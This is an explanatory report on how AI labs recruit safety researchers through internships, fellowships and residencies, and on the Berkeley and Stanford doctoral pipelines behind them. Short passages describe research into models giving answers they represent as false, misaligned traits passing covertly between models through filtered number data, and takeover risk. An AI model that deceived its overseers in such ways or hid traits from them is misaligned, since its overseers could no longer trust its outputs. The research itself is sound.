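An internship lets a lab watch someone work before making a permanent offer. Three months at 40 hours a week gives a manager about 500 hours of work to judge, far more than interviews provide. The student finds out whether the work suits them and can use more computing power than most universities have.

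The student and the manager often write a paper together. If no job follows, the student can still use the research in a dissertation, and the lab still has the result. The manager can also vouch for the student later, which is useful because a dissertation advisor's recommendation is weak evidence of how someone works on a lab's large shared projects.

By 2019 OpenAI had designed its internship with hiring in mind. It wanted students in the final year of a doctorate or undergraduate degree who could start a job within a year of the internship. Interns would work with a team for at least three months from May. OpenAI preferred people with a strong body of research, especially first-author papers. This preference probably helped students in large, active research groups, of which Berkeley and Stanford have many.

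### OpenAI's programmes for outsiders

OpenAI started two programmes in 2018 for people who wanted to move into AI, and later replaced both with a residency.

| Programme | Length and pay | Who could apply | Places | Published hiring results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, from June 2018 | Three months, $7,500 a month in 2018 | People from under-represented groups, in US time zones and with permission to work there | Eight in 2018, eight in 2019 | At least one from the first class |
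| Fellows, from 2018 | Six months, paid like a selective Bay Area software internship | People without a formal background in AI | Six in each of the first two classes | "A number" of the first class, all six of the second |
| Residency, from April 2022 | Six months on full salary, $210,000 a year in 2025 | Researchers and engineers from other fields | About 30 a year by 2025 | Nearly everyone who did well received an offer |

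The OpenAI fellowship wasn't open to current doctoral students. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. Fellows spent two months on a set course of study and four on a research project, and OpenAI gave priority to people who could stay on afterwards. Mordatch's name on the notice suggests that he was working at OpenAI in 2018, despite his job at Carnegie Mellon.

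Sam McCandlish, the Stanford physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the first six OpenAI Fellows. Hall (2018) reports in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that all six wrote or contributed to papers. McCandlish had trained as a researcher at Stanford, but OpenAI hired him through a programme for people new to machine learning. OpenAI hired everyone in the second class, whose backgrounds included classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019).

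The scholars' programme was open to people with even less experience. OpenAI (2018) asked for Python programming and some calculus and linear algebra, and called it a "common myth" that working in AI requires a doctorate. Scholars could study from home and had at least an hour of video calls with a mentor each week. OpenAI received more than 700 applications for the eight places in the first class.

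One of those eight, Christine Payne, had earned a physics degree at Princeton and then studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford. She then became a fellow and later, as Christine McLeavey, managed OpenAI's Multimodal team, a job outside safety.

When it announced the residency, OpenAI reported that its earlier programmes had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, one in six of its technical staff. It mentioned one person going into safety, Jonathan Ward, a former scholar and fellow who would return in 2022 as a researcher on the alignment team. Ward credited the programmes with helping him "acquire a research taste". Others from the programmes may have joined the alignment team, but the known effect on safety staffing is small.

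Lazarus (2025) reports in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* that the manager of OpenAI's residency told an information session it is not meant for people doing doctorates in machine learning or for employees of other labs. Everyone who had received a permanent offer by then had accepted it. A later notice, copied by Opportunity Desk, lists the pay as $18,300 a month, slightly more than in 2025, but offers less assurance of a job, since only "some" residents might be considered for one.

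### Student posts at Google

Google DeepMind takes current students, but usually not as a direct step to a permanent job. Its Student Researcher Program is open to bachelor's, master's and doctoral students for 12 to 24 weeks, and they must work in a Google office at least four days a week. A single application covers all of Google's AI teams, so a student who wants to work on safety may be placed on a different team.

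Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026) describes the post as "non-conversion eligible" and meant for students who won't be looking for full-time work straight afterwards. *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2024* has the same rule. The Fall 2026 post pays $118,000 to $157,000 a year, or roughly $27,000 to $36,000 for 12 weeks.

Google also offers a summer internship of 12 to 14 weeks at the same rate, for doctoral students in their second-to-last year. The notice, Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026), neither rules out nor offers a job afterward. A student in either post can still write a paper with the lab's researchers and get to know a manager who might recommend them later. Google has not published how many of these students it eventually hired, for safety or other work.

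### Money for safety doctorates

OpenAI has also supported students who stayed at their universities. In December 2023 it launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The programme included a one-year fellowship of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half to pay for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience of alignment research.

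OpenAI generally planned to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, not their universities, would decide how to use it. It also planned to invite grant winners to a Slack workspace with its researchers and to arrange office hours. OpenAI would get to know the students' work, as it would during an internship, while they stayed at their universities. But it dissolved the Superalignment team about five months later, and there are no published figures on how many of the students it hired.

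The Vitalik Buterin fellowship has funded doctoral students in AI safety since the early 2020s. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it covers tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Students with this funding can choose a safety topic that their advisor's grants wouldn't cover.

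Of the 15 fellows listed, six were at Berkeley and two at Stanford, or 53% together. Ten of the 15 studied in the United States, so the two universities had eight of the ten American fellows, compared with about 4% of American computer science doctorates. The group is small and the institute selected it, but it suggests that students who already cared about AI safety were heavily concentrated at Berkeley. Labs looking for such students would have found many of them there without favouring Berkeley's name.

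Two of the six Berkeley fellows were at labs by April 2025, Erik Jones at Anthropic and Erik Jenner at Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute now discourages fellows from moving to companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, even to join a safety team, because it considers such moves harmful on balance. New fellows must agree to give half their gross pay, including half of any stock options, to charity if they take such a job within two years of finishing. It is unclear whether Jones and Jenner had to agree to this. The institute did not accept applications in autumn 2026 and is reconsidering the programme.

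### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship programme seems to be the largest of these routes into safety work. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025, and mainly wanted mid-career technical people moving into AI safety. Fellows worked full-time with Anthropic mentors but were not employees, and each was supposed to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

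Anthropic offered fellowships of about two months to the class due to start in October 2025, plus another four months if the collaboration was going well. The class had 32 people, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). One was Bilgehan Sel, a doctoral student in computer engineering at Virginia Tech.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had taken on more than 200 fellows and was offering four-month places with a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 65% of fellows had published research from the programme. In one project, fellows had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only if the two shared the same base model. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, even after careful filtering of the numbers.

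More than 35% of the fellows from past classes had joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. Anthropic doesn't give the size of those classes, but if 150 of the 200 fellows had finished, the programme had supplied more than 50 safety researchers in under two years. The Berkeley and Stanford groups with traceable alumni have produced about a dozen people with clear or probable safety jobs across all three labs. The difference is large, though the alumni records are incomplete and some of Anthropic's fellows may have studied at the two universities.

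The programme also complicates counts based on author lists, because fellows often co-author papers with Anthropic's staff though they aren't employees.

### Commuting distance

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, about half an hour by train from Berkeley and an hour from Stanford. A student at either university can work at a lab without moving and still see their advisor. If proximity matters, nearby students should be more likely to turn internships into jobs.

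Eight of OpenAI's 14 interns in 2016 were doctoral students. All four from Berkeley and Stanford took permanent jobs there, but of the four studying in Europe, only Houthooft, from Ghent, did. If OpenAI had picked five of the eight at random, there would have been a 7% chance of including all four Berkeley and Stanford students.

This fits the idea that distance mattered, but the two groups differed in other ways. The three Europeans who didn't stay all arrived in the August batch, so they had less time to prove themselves by January. Two of the local students also had an advisor working at OpenAI.

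People who kept a university affiliation while working at a lab provide a second test.

| Name | University affiliation | Lab | Near the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Berkeley, finishing a doctorate | OpenAI, from 2015 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley, doctorate until 2017 | OpenAI, from 2016 | Yes |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley professor on leave | OpenAI, 2016–17 | Yes |
| Micah Carroll | Berkeley doctoral student on leave | OpenAI, as of December 2025 | Yes |
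| Anca Dragan | Berkeley professor on leave | Google DeepMind, by August 2024 | Google has offices nearby |
| Sam Bowman | New York University professor, later on leave | Anthropic, from 2022 | No |
| Mitchell L. Gordon | MIT professor | OpenAI, as of December 2025 | No |

Five of the seven had a university near one of their lab's offices. That figure exaggerates the effect of distance, because a search for Berkeley and Stanford people tends to find people who lived nearby. The two East Coast professors held both posts despite living far away. Bowman led a research group in New York during his first two years at Anthropic.

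Distance probably matters more to students than to professors on full leave, who have less reason to be on campus every week. Schulman and Christiano both finished Berkeley doctorates after starting at OpenAI, which would have been harder from New York. Studying within commuting distance may therefore have helped Berkeley and Stanford students in the early years, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose those particular people.

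### Open applications and the universities' advantage

The newer programmes have probably reduced the two universities' share of safety hires. Anthropic, for example, doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

The share of Berkeley and Stanford graduates on a safety team can fall even as their number rises. Suppose a team of 30 includes six of them, or 20%. If it then hires 30 former fellows, two of whom trained at Berkeley or Stanford, the number of graduates from the two schools rises to eight but their share falls to 13%.

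Location and connections may still help applicants even when anyone can apply. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials and lets fellows work remotely, but it also offers them desks at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Applicants must name referees, which probably helps students whose professors know the lab's researchers. Fellows receive a monthly stipend and a mentor but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so the fellowship is a less complete trial than an internship. OpenAI hasn't said whether it will hire any of the fellows.

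The labs don't publish summaries of where their fellows studied. If they hired fellows in proportion to the two universities' share of American computer science doctorates, about two of every 50 would come from Berkeley or Stanford. A much higher number would mean that the two universities' advantage had survived open applications. Most of Anthropic's fellows are named on published research, so someone could check their backgrounds one by one.

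## Students who left doctorates unfinished for safety jobs

Some Berkeley doctoral students joined a lab's safety staff before finishing their degrees. The clearest example is Collin Burns, who left Berkeley for OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 he very nearly became, or briefly was, the US government's chief evaluator of AI models. Other students have stayed enrolled while working at a lab.

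### Leaving, taking leave and staying enrolled

The table separates students who left for good, took leave or worked at a lab while still enrolled, and includes one from Princeton.

| Name | University and advisors | Lab | Safety job? | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Berkeley; Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt | OpenAI, by December 2023 | Yes | Left |
| Micah Carroll | Berkeley; Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell | OpenAI, as of December 2025 | Yes | On leave |
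| Erik Jenner | Berkeley; Stuart Russell | Google DeepMind, from February 2025 | Yes | Unclear; CHAI still listed him as a student in September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley; Umesh Vazirani | OpenAI, from 2016 | Yes | Enrolled, finished in 2017 |
| John Schulman | Berkeley; Pieter Abbeel | OpenAI, from December 2015 | Not at first | Enrolled, finished in 2016 |
| Howard Yen | Princeton; Danqi Chen | Anthropic, as of 2026 | Not stated | On leave |

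The date of Schulman's degree comes from a CNBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Is Joining Anthropic*. Yen's entry comes from Princeton professor Danqi Chen's page, which lists him as a current student. So the practice isn't limited to Berkeley and Stanford, though Yen may not be working on safety.

Short appointments are harder to classify. One Berkeley student's online CV lists a doctorate begun in autumn 2023, with a question mark for the end date, and a student researcher post at Google DeepMind in autumn 2025. Nothing in it suggests that he has left Berkeley or that the post was in safety.

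No Stanford student is documented as having left a doctorate for a lab's safety team in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that none did. *dan's lab*, for example, lists Stanford alumni by degree and year, so it may omit students who left without a degree.

### Collin Burns's career

Burns published his best-known Berkeley paper in December 2022, during the second year of his machine learning doctorate. He lists on his website two earlier papers with Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks that introduced tests for language models, one of them in mathematics.

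At OpenAI, Collin Burns joined the Superalignment team and was first author of its December 2023 paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. He had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). MeriTalk reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him at Anthropic from December 2024. The publication list *Collin Burns* includes two papers from his time there. The title of the first, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), suggests he had returned to the question he studied at Berkeley.

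In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. Accounts differ on what happened next. Elizabeth Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

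According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, Burns was already director when officials asked him to resign because the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company over military use of its models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also calls him the previous director and says he lasted four days.

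Burns's website listed no employer in July 2026, and no report of a new job had appeared by early December. The website also doesn't list a degree.

### Finding a model's knowledge without labels

RLHF rewards a false answer if the human judges believe it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get around this by ignoring the model's output and looking for the answer in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, has four steps:

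1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two statements must be true and the other false.
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
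4. Train a probe, a very simple function that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Training only pushes its probabilities to behave as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. If p₁ is the probability it gives the "Yes" statement and p₂ the probability it gives the "No" statement, the loss for one question is:

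loss = ( p₁ − (1 − p₂) )² + ( min(p₁, p₂) )²

The first term is the consistency loss. If the probe gives "Cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and "Cats are not mammals" a probability of 0.2, the second figure implies a probability of 0.8 that cats are mammals. This differs from 0.9 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller of the probe's two probabilities, 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.05.

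| "Cats are mammals" | "Cats are not mammals" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The third row shows why consistency isn't enough, since a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent but useless. The fourth row shows the opposite problem, since a probe that called every statement false would have no confidence loss.

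The method answers the question by averaging the two estimates that cats are mammals, 0.9 and 0.8, to get 0.85. But the last row of the table has the same loss as the first, with the answers reversed, so the probe can sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, which requires some knowledge of the right answers. They also outlined a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

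They tested six models on ten sets of questions. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of those sets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the method missed.

A test more relevant to safety put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to prompt the model to continue the pattern. Most of the models weren't misled, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result best supports the idea of separating what a model represents as true from what it outputs, but it comes from a single model that was led into mistakes, not one that was trying to deceive anybody.

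The method's main weakness is that truth isn't the only feature that reverses between a statement and its opposite. Whether a particular politician would agree with the statement also reverses, and a probe that found that feature could have just as low a loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) was one of several papers to question whether the method finds knowledge. Still, the method was an original attempt at a problem OpenAI was about to build a team around, so it is easy to see why the company wanted Burns even though he hadn't finished his doctorate.

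### How common unfinished doctorates are

People in AI safety used to joke that dropping out of a doctorate was the qualification for the field. Of eleven safety researchers interviewed in about 2022, three had dropped out of one, and almost all the rest had finished one or were still doing one. One of the three, William Saunders, left a machine learning doctorate before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

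Another three of the eleven, Vael Gates, Dan Hendrycks and Scott Emmons, completed doctorates at Berkeley. The interviewer warned that the eleven weren't a random sample. All eleven had also entered the field, so the interviews couldn't show what happened to people who dropped out and didn't find a job in it.

A reader who thought the interviews overstated the importance of doctorates looked up the research staff of three non-profits. One in eight at Redwood Research had started a doctorate, as had five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center. Many of the researchers, then, had never begun one. The figures include people who finished, so they are only upper limits on the share who dropped out. They are also several years old, the organisations were tiny, and the labs may hire differently.

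In the Berkeley records, Shah, Toyer, Carlini, Jenner and Carroll are the five former or current doctoral students from CHAI and the robustness groups who have clear safety jobs at the labs. Jenner and Carroll apparently took theirs before finishing their doctorates. Adding Burns, who has since left the labs, makes it three of six. That share is surprisingly high, but it is a rough figure that would change a lot with one or two more names. Even so, leaving early clearly isn't rare among the Berkeley students who went into this work.

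### Whether to finish

The reader who made the tally had heard some safety researchers argue that doctorates take too long, give students little idea of whether their research helps with alignment, and reward less relevant work. The length matters most to people who expect dangerous AI soon. In November 2026 Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. A student who started a five-year doctorate that autumn would finish in 2031.

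Christiano finished his own doctorate and, as far as is known, hasn't told students to drop out. Burns was already doing safety research in his second year, when he wrote his paper on latent knowledge, which also counts against the argument's assumption that useful work begins after the doctorate.

OpenAI offered recruits computing power as well as a sense of urgency. Burns's Berkeley project needed only a small probe and six existing models, but he could hardly have studied how to supervise OpenAI's strongest models from a university. It is unclear how much computing power he gained by moving. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* relays a TechCrunch report that the team never received the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised, which fits Leike's complaint when he resigned.

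Pay is the simplest argument for leaving a doctorate for a lab. OpenAI's residents, who were new to the field, earned $210,000 a year in 2025, more than five times the $40,000 stipend of a Buterin fellow. In response, the Future of Life Institute requires new fellows who join a lab to give away half their pay. Someone on a resident's salary would still keep $105,000 before tax, so the rule is probably more a statement of disapproval than a financial deterrent.

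While at Berkeley, Burns made a good case for independence. He told an interviewer that too many alignment researchers were working on the same few approaches, such as debate and other ways to improve human supervision, and that he wanted more people to start again from first principles. A doctoral student can do that with the approval of one or two professors, while at a lab the company decides which teams exist. But Burns's June 2025 paper suggests that Anthropic let him continue with an unusual idea of his own, so moving to a lab doesn't have to mean giving up independent research.

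Several of the interviewed researchers recommended working closely with an experienced mentor to develop research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Professors are supposed to provide this mentoring, but the labs' fellowships now come with mentors too, and the leaders of Anthropic's first interpretability paper had no doctorates. A student whose advisor knows little about safety may well get better training at a lab.

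A doctorate also means that a researcher can leave for a university if a safety job ends. The Superalignment team lasted only ten months, and Fortune (2024) relayed a report that other research groups would absorb its work. Mengzhou Xia, who finished her doctorate at Princeton under Chen in 2025, had an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon lined up while she was at OpenAI. Most universities wouldn't consider someone without a doctorate for that post.

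Burns didn't seem to need a doctorate to stay in AI research. He was at Anthropic within about four months of appearing on Fortune's list of departures, and nobody cited his unfinished degree when he lost the government job. A leave of absence, like Carroll's, gives a student most of the benefits of a lab job and the option of returning to the doctorate for as long as the university allows. Nathan Hu did things in the other order, starting a Stanford doctorate after working at Anthropic. The case for finishing first is strongest for people who want to be professors, and fairly weak for those who are sure they want to work at a lab.

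### Counts based on awarded doctorates

Many sources list only finished degrees, and a count based on them would miss Burns, Carroll and probably Jenner. Suppose a safety team of 30 includes six former Berkeley doctoral students, three of whom never finished. Berkeley's feeder share would be 20% if all six count and 10% if only the graduates do. The core and wide counts therefore include unfinished doctorates.

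Early hiring also distorts the base rate, which counts only awarded degrees. Berkeley awarded 44 doctorates in computer science in 2024. If four more students had left for the labs instead of graduating that year, the census figure would be 8% below the full count of 48. Early hiring therefore adds to Berkeley's share of the labs' staff while reducing the number used to judge whether that share is large.

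Christiano was on OpenAI's staff in January 2017 but received his doctorate later that year, so a count of degree holders made at the time would have omitted him, though one based on his current biography would include him. Even a university's page may not show whether someone finished. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes Sam Toyer as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2024, about the usual length of a doctorate, but doesn't mention a degree.

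## Which advisors trained them, and what advisors changed

Among the Berkeley and Stanford professors whose alumni can be traced, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel have the most former students in safety jobs at the three labs. Both teach at Berkeley but have Stanford doctorates, so the two universities are hard to treat as separate sources. Showing that advisors caused their students to go into safety is even harder, because several students were worried about AI before they chose a research group.

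### The advisors and their former students

The table covers eight Berkeley professors and six at Stanford. It includes anyone they advised who has held a safety job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including people who have since left. Scott Emmons and Erik Jones are probable cases. Eric Wallace now counts as a clear one because the ASSET Center's notice for a March 2026 talk, *Eric Wallace (OpenAI)*, describes his job as making the next generation of language models safer, more robust and more private.

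Full credit gives every advisor one point per student, and split credit divides that point among co-advisors.

| Advisor | University | People with lab safety jobs | Full credit | Split credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Shah, Toyer, Jenner, Carroll, Emmons (probably) | 5 | 3.83 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Schulman, Achiam, Shah | 3 | 2.33 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Burns, Jones (probably) | 2 | 1.50 |
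| Dan Klein | Berkeley | Burns, Wallace | 2 | 1.00 |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | Carlini | 1 | 1.00 |
| Umesh Vazirani | Berkeley | Christiano | 1 | 1.00 |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Shah, Carroll | 2 | 0.83 |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Wallace | 1 | 0.50 |
| Noah Goodman | Stanford | Mu | 1 | 1.00 |
| Christopher Manning | Stanford | Bowman | 1 | 0.50 |
| Chris Potts | Stanford | Bowman | 1 | 0.50 |
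| Percy Liang | Stanford | None confirmed | 0 | 0 |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Stanford | None confirmed | 0 | 0 |
| Chelsea Finn | Stanford | None confirmed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 people | 20 | 14 |

Giving each co-advisor full credit inflates the totals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Perry introduced Shah as a fifth-year student working with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, so full credit counts him three times. Those three professors have ten points between them but advised only seven different people. Dividing ten by the 14 placements would give them 71%, when the true figure is half.

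Dividing credit for Shah equally among three advisors is also crude, because it leaves out whoever supervised his first three years, which he spent on program synthesis.

With credit split among co-advisors, Russell accounts for 27% of the 14 people, Abbeel for 17% and Steinhardt for 11%, or 55% together. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the shares, which gives 0.142 here. Since 1 ÷ 0.142 is about 7, the placements are as concentrated as if seven advisors had trained two people each. That concentration is moderate, given that 11 of the 14 professors have at least one placement.

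The true concentration is probably lower, because the table leaves out advisors in other fields. At least seven more people with a Berkeley or Stanford doctorate or postdoc have worked on safety at the labs: Geoffrey Irving, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Long Ouyang, Tom Henighan, Mitchell L. Gordon and Alex Turner. The first six have Stanford ties. Turner was a research fellow at CHAI, but CHAI doesn't name his mentor on its page. Adding all seven lowers Berkeley's share of the total from 86% to 62%, and Russell's share to 18%, or 23% if he was Turner's mentor.

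The totals for individual advisors may also be incomplete, because the Stanford NLP Group doesn't list who advised each of its alumni. Some of its alumni at the labs may be Liang's or Hashimoto's students, but only two of the group's former doctoral students have confirmed safety jobs, and the table already includes both. Esin Durmus, a former postdoc with Hashimoto and Dan Jurafsky, would add half a point to Hashimoto's total if her work on societal impacts counts as safety.

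The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page on Pieter Abbeel is also incomplete, listing 11 doctoral students but omitting Peter Chen and Rocky Duan. It dates Joshua Achiam's doctorate to 2021, more than three years after he started working full-time at OpenAI, so he too took a safety job before finishing.

### Professors who crossed between Berkeley and Stanford

Six of the 14 advisors earned their doctorates at Berkeley or Stanford and now teach at the other. Dorsa Sadigh, who was a doctoral student at Berkeley's CHAI and is now a roboticist at Stanford, also made this move.

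| Professor | Doctorate | Teaches at |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Stanford, 1986 | Berkeley |
| Pieter Abbeel | Stanford, 2008, under Andrew Ng | Berkeley |
| Dan Klein | Stanford | Berkeley |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford, under Percy Liang | Berkeley |
| Percy Liang | Berkeley, 2011, under Michael Jordan and Dan Klein | Stanford |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Berkeley, 2017 | Stanford |
| Chelsea Finn | Berkeley | Stanford |

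The dates for Russell and Sadigh come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Abbeel's from KVAB (a Belgian academy of sciences), and Liang's from Stanford HAI.

Collin Burns was advised by Steinhardt and by Klein, who had helped train Steinhardt's own advisor, Liang. Klein trained Liang at Berkeley after leaving Stanford. Liang then went to Stanford and trained Steinhardt, who later joined Klein at Berkeley.

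Sadigh moved from Berkeley to Stanford, where she advised Erdem Biyik, who then went to Berkeley as a postdoc under Russell and Dragan. Professors also keep working with people at the other university. ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper by Steinhardt, Liang, Hashimoto and others on using AI agents to bring out particular behaviours in language models.

Stanford deserves some indirect credit for Berkeley's placements. Russell, Abbeel, Klein and Steinhardt all earned their doctorates at Stanford, and they account for 8.67 of the 12 people (72%) whom the Berkeley professors in the table advised. But the credit is limited, because Russell finished his doctorate 30 years before OpenAI hired its first safety researchers, and Stanford can hardly have taught him how to prepare students for those jobs.

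The alumni lists don't show Berkeley and Stanford exchanging more people with each other than with similar departments, which we would expect if the two formed a network of their own. By February 2025, more than 20 of the NLP Group's former doctoral students had faculty jobs or had one lined up. Two were at Berkeley, two at Princeton and two at MIT. Three of CHAI's former doctoral students became professors, one each at Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

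Jason D. Lee's career fits the same pattern. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, did a postdoc with Jordan at Berkeley, taught at Princeton, worked at Google DeepMind and then joined Berkeley's faculty. His website doesn't mention a safety role. Berkeley and Stanford seem to be part of a larger group of leading departments rather than a closed pair.

The two universities' combined feeder share is therefore more reliable than either university's share alone, because it doesn't depend on how people like Burns or Biyik are divided between them. But the advisors' groups differ even though the advisors are linked. Steinhardt studied under Liang, and two of Steinhardt's students took clear or probable safety jobs at labs, while none of Liang's students is confirmed to have done so. Steinhardt himself worked at OpenAI after his doctorate, but his biographies don't name his team.

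### Selection

An advisor's students may end up in safety jobs because people who already care about AI risk choose that advisor. If so, many of them would probably have gone into safety anyway. The advisor may also have taught them methods and topics the labs needed, or introduced them to people who were hiring. All three explanations could apply to the same student.

The best dated evidence is for selection, meaning that students already cared about safety when they joined an advisor's group. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, Shah was already convinced that safety was important when he joined CHAI in his fourth year, around autumn 2017. He had also run effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority.

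CHAI clearly changed what Shah worked on, though it doesn't seem to have been the original reason for his concern. But he was already at Berkeley, and CHAI's researchers there may have helped convince him before he joined.

Turner had less encouragement. In *Swimming Upstream*, he writes that he wanted to switch to safety in the second year of his doctorate, but his advisor didn't think preparing for more advanced AI was important. He worried about giving up a paid research position with no promise of money after the summer. Then CHAI accepted him, and his later fellowship there let him work on a subject he had already chosen against his advisor's judgment.

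Paul Christiano joined a lab without having had an advisor who worked on safety. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) records his discussion of AI risk with the grant-maker while he was a student in Berkeley's theory group, seven months before OpenAI launched and about two years before he finished his doctorate. Vazirani's group may have improved his mathematics, but he was already advising other people on AI risk.

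Christiano's dissertation, on learning from "untrusted users", also weakens the idea that advisors determine topics. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes Steinhardt's Stanford research as "Learning from Untrusted Data". The two men had different advisors at different universities, but both had been undergraduates at MIT, where Greg Brockman of OpenAI knew them. Interests they shared before graduate school explain the resemblance at least as well as their advisors' teaching does.

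Both later advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, according to the Hertz Foundation and Filan (2021). Open Philanthropy also gave Jesse Mu a fellowship during his Stanford doctorate, according to his website. People interested in AI risk could therefore find money and colleagues at both universities without going through a professor.

Burns had worked with Steinhardt before starting his doctorate, so they knew each other's research when Steinhardt became his advisor. *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*, an interview about his December 2022 paper, calls him a second-year student, so he probably enrolled in autumn 2021. The first paper that Burns lists with Steinhardt had already appeared at a conference that spring.

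Other applicants chose groups with safety in mind too. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Gleave wrote a guide to careers and doctoral applications for people who wanted to work on beneficial AI. He had helped with admissions, and the guide answered the questions prospective researchers asked him most. In November 2021, AI Safety Support held a panel where four doctoral students in AI safety discussed how to find a supervisor at a university with no safety faculty, and whether to put safety work or a good advisor first. Students who ask these questions have usually already decided to work on safety.

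These accounts come from people who entered the field. Accounts from students who arrived at CHAI worried about AI and then lost interest would be just as relevant, but nobody interviews them about it.

### Training

Training can still be useful to students who chose their group. Adam Gleave of FAR AI argues that a good advisor speeds up learning. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week then gets feedback weekly instead of twice a year.

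But this teaches students to predict whether an idea will work, not whether it matters for safety. Gleave and colleagues think a doctorate does very little to teach the second skill unless other people in the programme care about alignment. If they are right, CHAI could teach students to choose safety problems, while an ordinary machine learning group could teach only the methods. Gleave and colleagues also point out that students learn from postdocs, older students and other professors, so some of what looks like an advisor's influence comes from the whole group.

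Abbeel's students fit this distinction fairly well. John Schulman learned reinforcement learning from him and took up alignment years later. Achiam studied safe exploration with Abbeel and continued the work at OpenAI, so his doctorate supplied both the method and the topic. Nicholas Carlini and Jones also continued their Berkeley research at the labs, Carlini on attacks against neural networks and Jones on searching for model failures. Such continued research is better evidence of training than a job title, because it shows the lab using what the person had learned.

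The value of this training may be falling, at least at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that his team usually knows what safety work it needs to do, and that the hard part is adding it to Gemini without damaging something else. Over the previous year or two, the team had increasingly wanted people who would implement obvious ideas and had given more weight to software engineering relative to machine learning research, though Shah still valued research taste. Gleave and colleagues think engineers learn to implement ideas faster in a good team than in a doctorate.

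### Introductions

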